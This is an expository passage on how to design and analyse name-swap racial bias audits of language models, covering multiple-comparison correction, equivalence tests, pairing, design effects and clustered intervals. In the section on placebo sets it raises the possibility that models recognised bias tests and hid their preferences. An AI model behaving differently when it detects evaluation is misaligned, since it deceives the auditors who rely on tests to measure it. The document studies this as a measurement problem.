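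Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, argued that the format of the question explains much of this disagreement. Fourteen models judged 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, appeals with Asian names scored 0.05 points higher than those with white names, and appeals with Black names scored 0.09 points higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, those with Asian names placed 0.067 positions lower than those with white names (95% interval 0.017 to 0.116), and Black names showed no effect.

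The models also divided $10,000 among several people. They almost always split it equally when the appeals differed only in the name. When the appeals also described different situations, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that obvious audits understate bias. However, part of the increase may be chance, because these are absolute gaps and their noise floor also rises when models stop splitting the money equally.

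### The same profiles in three formats

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each domain, they combined 12 profiles with 40 full names, ten for each of four racial groups, to make 480 applications. Five models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. Three of the models were proprietary (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two were open-weight (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3).

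There were four kinds of ranking set, with 150 of each per domain:

| Set | Names | Profiles | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious audit | One from each racial group | Identical | Repeats the usual test |
| Irrelevant detail | Same race and gender | Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | Shows whether ties are specific to race |
| Disguised audit | One from each racial group | Different quality | Measures the racial gap |
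| Placebo | Same race and gender | Different quality | Measures the gap that arises without a racial difference |

In the disguised sets, each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each list position, so neither quality nor position could create a racial gap by itself.

The test fixed in advance was whether the gap between Black and White applicants in hiring reversed between rating and ranking. It did not. The difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval, −0.15 to 0.17, is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk found. The separate gaps are more informative:

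| Black minus White | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Hiring, yes-or-no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Hiring, disguised ranking | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to 0.20 |

### Correcting for 36 comparisons

The audit had 36 planned contrasts, one for each combination of three domains, three formats and four group comparisons (three racial and one for gender). If there were no true differences, about two would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/36, the next with 0.05 × 2/36, and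 so on. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, along with all smaller ones.

None of the 36 contrasts met the correction threshold. The lending rating gap came closest, with an interval that implies a p-value of about 0.0024, but the threshold for the smallest of 36 p-values is 0.0014. With 36 independent tests and no true differences, the smallest p-value would be this low about 8% of the time. Since the hiring gap has the same sign and almost the same size, a small rating advantage for Black names remains plausible. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge this possibility but say only that the advantage did not meet the correction threshold.

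Correction also reduces a study's power. The smallest detectable effect is the true effect that would give a significant result 80% of the time. For an uncorrected test it is about 2.8 standard errors, which for hiring ratings is 2.8 × 0.023 = 0.064 points. If a single effect has to meet the 0.0014 threshold, it is about 4.04 standard errors, or 0.093 points, slightly more than the 0.090 that Lukk found. Failing the correction is therefore weak evidence against an effect of that size, and the confidence intervals are more informative.

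### Why the ranking result is conclusive only for hiring

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests, using Lukk's published effects as margins (0.090 points for rating and 0.067 positions for ranking). In hiring, the 90% interval for the rating gap reached 0.084 points, so the data exclude an advantage as large as Lukk's but not one slightly smaller. The intervals for the lending and triage ratings also lie inside the margin.

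The ranking data were at first too noisy for this test. Even if an estimate is exactly zero, its 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side, and the test can pass only if that distance is smaller than the margin.

| Ranking data | Standard error (positions) | 1.645 standard errors | Can pass a margin of 0.067? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, original | 0.090 | 0.148 | No |
| Hiring, extended | 0.027 | 0.044 | Yes |
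| Lending | 0.047 | 0.077 | No |
| Triage | 0.083 | 0.137 | No |

After seeing the original hiring estimate, Vohra and Ravikiran collected another 3,000 rankings and reported them separately from the planned tests. With both samples combined, the gap was +0.008 positions (−0.044 to 0.060), and the equivalence test ruled out a gap larger than 0.052 in either direction. In lending and triage, a penalty of 0.067 is still possible.

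Even in hiring, the conclusion is narrow because the extended test compares Black and White names, while its margin comes from Lukk's result for Asian names. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black names, so a direct test of the reversal would apply the same margin to Asian names.

### Planted disparities and placebos

An audit may find no disparity because it can't detect one, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50, about half a position, as 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62), and one of 0.25 as 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25). It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. The analysis therefore recovers large disparities reliably, but the effects in dispute are well below 0.10.

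They also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. The rating gap for Black names was +0.193 points, and the ranking gap for Asian names was −0.064 positions. Both gaps have the same sign as in Lukk's results, but both intervals include zero, so they only weakly support the idea that the reversal depends on the original materials.

Neither check shows whether the models recognised race from the names. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by asking models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran did not run such a test, but list weak recognition of the names as a possible reason for small gaps.

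The placebo sets exposed a problem with another measurement, in which a list of options had suggested the answer to the models. In a separate session, the models saw their own earlier requests and chose the most likely purpose from the list. They labelled 70% of the disguised audits as tests of fairness, but they gave the same label to 74% of the placebos, which had no racial contrast, so the 70% figure is not good evidence that the disguise failed. When the models described the purpose in their own words, the figures fell to 2% for the audits and 5% for the placebos.

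The models tied all four candidates in every obvious audit, and also in every set that differed only in an irrelevant detail (a hobby or neighbourhood). The ties could reflect the candidates' otherwise identical content, or the models could have recognised a bias test and hidden a preference. The results do not settle which, because the models described 89% of both kinds of set as fairness or bias tests.

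Similar controls are useful for measuring other kinds of behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier instrument that used known positive controls. It keeps the earlier equivalence tests and the comparison of two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

### List position and uneven profiles

Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between these effects includes zero, so the data do not establish that position matters more than race or gender. Still, if an audit always listed the White candidate first, the position effect alone could look like a racial penalty larger than the one Lukk found.

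A check on the wording of the hiring prompt produced another false gap. Under two reworded instructions, applications with Black names averaged about 0.4 points less than those with White names, because a scheduling rule had given Black names the weaker profiles. The same applications had already averaged 2.96 for Black names and 3.39 for White names under the original wording. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the wordings on the same applications, rewording changed the racial gap by −0.01 and −0.02 points. Researchers who test a subset of their data can catch this error by comparing the baseline scores of the profiles each group received.

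The paper lists several other limits. Names are a weak signal of race and also suggest social class. Twelve synthetic profiles per domain and five models are small samples, and the wording check covered only hiring. The models could declare ties, so the ranking results may not apply to audits that force a strict order. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off. In an exploratory rerun of two models with reasoning on, the hiring rating gap fell from +0.075 to +0.009 points, though the two intervals overlap.

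### Why pairing narrows the interval

Giving every profile the same set of names prevents uneven comparisons and makes the gap more precise. If A and B are the scores of one profile under two names, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

A strong profile tends to score well under either name, so the two scores are positively correlated and their difference has a smaller variance than if they were independent. If both scores have standard deviation σ and correlation r, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r).

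In the hiring ratings, the standard deviation was 1.32 points, and the five models together gave 600 ratings for each racial group. With different applicants in each group, the standard error of the gap would have been about 1.32 × √(2/600) = 0.076. The actual standard error was 0.023, which is what we would expect if r were about 0.91. An audit with different applicants in each group would need about 11 times as many ratings for the same precision.

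Gaebler and colleagues show how little an unpaired comparison can reveal. Before swapping names, they compared the scores of real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants at the strictest cut-off and worse at the next, but the estimates were imprecise. Any gap could also have come from real differences in qualifications, an explanation that a name swap rules out.

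Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for comparisons between models too, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. In Miller's example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller reports that pairing reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but under the paper's formula the reduction is half, to 1/12. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power would then take about 730 questions instead of the 969 Miller reports.

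### Why 480 gaps count as fewer

Pairing removes differences in quality between profiles, but the racial gap itself can also vary from profile to profile. Suppose an invented hiring audit uses 12 profiles and 40 Black names, each matched with its own White name. Scoring every profile under both names in each pair gives 12 × 40 = 480 gaps. For profile i and name pair j,

gapᵢⱼ = δ + pᵢ + nⱼ + eᵢⱼ

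Here δ is the true average gap. The profile effect pᵢ is how much the gap for profile i differs from that average, and it has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The name effect nⱼ is the same difference for name pair j, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The residual eᵢⱼ covers everything else, including randomness in the model's answers, and has a standard deviation of 1.0.

An analyst who treats the gaps as independent would combine the three sources and divide by 480:

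SE = √[(0.3² + 0.2² + 1.0²) / 480] = 0.049, so the 95% interval is about ±0.10

But all 40 gaps from one profile share the same profile effect, and all 12 gaps from one name pair share the same name effect. If profiles and names both count as samples from larger sets,

SE = √(0.3²/12 + 0.2²/40 + 1.0²/480) = √(0.0075 + 0.0010 + 0.0021) = 0.103, so the interval is about ±0.20

The profile effects contribute most of the variance even though they are much smaller than the residual, because there are only 12 of them to average over. As with fixed and sampled prompts, the right interval depends on the claim:

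| Counted as samples | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Neither profiles nor names | ±0.09 |
| Names only | ±0.11 |
| Profiles only | ±0.19 |
| Profiles and names | ±0.20 |

The ratio of the correct variance to the one that assumes independence is the design effect. Here it is

1 + (40 − 1) × 0.080 + (12 − 1) × 0.035 = 4.5

where 0.080 and 0.035 are the shares of the total variance due to profiles and names. The 480 gaps therefore carry as much information as 480 / 4.5 ≈ 107 independent ones. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, four models answered 120 prompts five times each. On one outcome the design effect was 6.06, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 396 independent ones.

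Adding names to the invented audit would barely narrow its interval. Even with unlimited names, having only 12 profiles would leave an interval of ±0.17. An audit with 480 different profiles, each used once with one of the 40 name pairs, would need no more requests and would have an interval of about ±0.11.

### Clustered standard errors

In real data the variances are unknown, so analysts estimate the standard error from the gaps themselves. A clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for related questions, adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them:

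SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²

The clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one when gaps in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, because their deviations add up instead of mostly cancelling. When the gaps are unrelated, the two standard errors are close. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for clustering raised the standard error for one of Anthropic's models from 0.44 to 1.34.

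When profiles and names are crossed, as in the invented audit, analysts can combine two clustered variances:

Var = Var(clustered by profile) + Var(clustered by name) − Var(independent)

The subtraction is needed because both clustered variances include the independent part. With the true variances from the example, this gives 0.0097 + 0.0033 − 0.0024 = 0.0106, the same as before.

A random-effects regression is the other common method. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that one such regression reproduces Miller's paired and clustered estimators and extends them to more than two language models. A random intercept for each profile allows some profiles to be stronger than others, but the regression must also include a random slope if the racial gap varies between profiles.

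Published audits differ in which sources of variation they account for. Gaebler and colleagues clustered by the original application. Lukk's regression has random intercepts for language models but not for the 75 templates or 40 names, so its intervals may be too narrow. Vohra and Ravikiran added random intercepts for profiles, names and ranking sets. Dropping any one profile changed their main estimates by at most 0.02. With 12 equally weighted profiles, one profile's gap could still differ from the average by up to 0.02 × 11 = 0.22, so their main intervals may also understate the uncertainty about new profiles.

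The adjustment for clustering should be calculated on the quantity being estimated. *Who Gets Named* points out that comparisons between models are more precise when every model answers the same prompts. A design effect calculated from raw scores would widen the interval for such a comparison when it should be narrower. Calculating the gap for each pair before clustering avoids this.

### Small samples

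Using a multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the standard error is known accurately, but 12 profiles give only a rough estimate of how much profiles vary. Student's t distribution allows for this. Its multiplier for the invented audit is about 2.16, which widens the interval from ±0.20 to ±0.22. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) makes this kind of adjustment for 6,684 paired scenarios built from 115 templates.

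Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of clusters affects the coverage of confidence intervals. Each simulated test had 100 maths problems drawn from 10 to 100 templates. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true score.

| Templates × problems from each | Treating problems as independent | Resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|
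| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

An audit with 12 profiles has about as many clusters as the last row of the table. Resampling whole profiles would therefore be much better than ignoring them, but the interval could still be too narrow. The shortfall from ignoring profiles should be smaller than in the table, because profiles explain 8% of the variance in the invented audit, while templates explained about three quarters of it in Qiu's data.

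Qiu's remedy is to estimate the variation between sources from earlier data and widen the independent interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% on the maths tests. An auditor could estimate the variation from a pilot study with other profiles.

The textbook interval for a single rate is also too narrow in small samples. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that textbook 95% intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95% coverage. They recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one for a single rate, and Bayesian models for small paired or clustered datasets.

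In the clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only the Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. It had an advantage because the true values came from the same distribution that it used as its prior. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the textbook ones. Miller considers the textbook method sufficient for large tests, and Bowyer and colleagues mostly agree. For an audit, though, "large" should refer to the number of profiles and names, so 480 gaps from 12 profiles are still a small sample.

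### Repeated runs at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, hosted models can give different answers to the same request. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), accuracy on a college maths test varied across 20 identical runs at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Vohra and Ravikiran also used temperature zero, and note that their equivalence bounds leave out variation between runs.

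Repeating the whole audit a few times shows how large this variation is. Averaging the repeats reduces it, but doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of profiles and names. If half the residual variance in the invented audit came from randomness in the answers, running every request ten times would narrow the interval only from ±0.20 to ±0.19.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it can change the quantity being measured. Suppose a model says yes to one applicant with probability 0.51 and to another with probability 0.49. At temperature zero, the first always gets a yes and the second always gets a no, so a 2-point gap becomes 100 points. An audit should use the same temperature as the application it describes. If the answer is a single word and its probability is available, the auditor can compare the probabilities directly and avoid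 sampling noise.

### What a report should state

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends fixing the unit of analysis, the plan for multiple comparisons and the rule for ending data collection in advance. The report should then give the number of clusters and how strongly results within them correlate. For a counterfactual gap, it should also define the estimand, which is the exact quantity the audit tries to estimate. The invented audit might report the following, if the average gap were +0.15 points:

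| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average change in a 1–5 rating when a Black name replaces a White one, for this model and for profiles and names like these |
| Sampling units | 12 profiles and 40 name pairs, both treated as samples; 480 gaps |
| Signed gap with interval | +0.15 points (95% interval −0.07 to 0.37) |
| Noise floor | Chance alone would give an average absolute gap of 0.08 |
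| Smallest detectable effect | 0.31 points with 80% power, before correction |
| Number of comparisons | One of 12 planned, with Benjamini-Hochberg correction |
| Prompt variants | Five wordings, with gaps from +0.08 to +0.21 |

The last row is needed because the interval above it covers only one wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied evaluations in which one language model judges text, and counted the choice of judge and the phrasing of the prompt as sources of error. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. More data made coverage worse, because the intervals narrowed around a result that still depended on one prompt and one judge.

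If the report had treated all 480 gaps as independent, its interval would have been 0.05 to 0.25, and readers would have concluded that the model favours Black applicants. The wider interval is consistent with no gap, a small penalty, or an advantage of more than a third of a point. The auditors would need more profiles to find out which is right.
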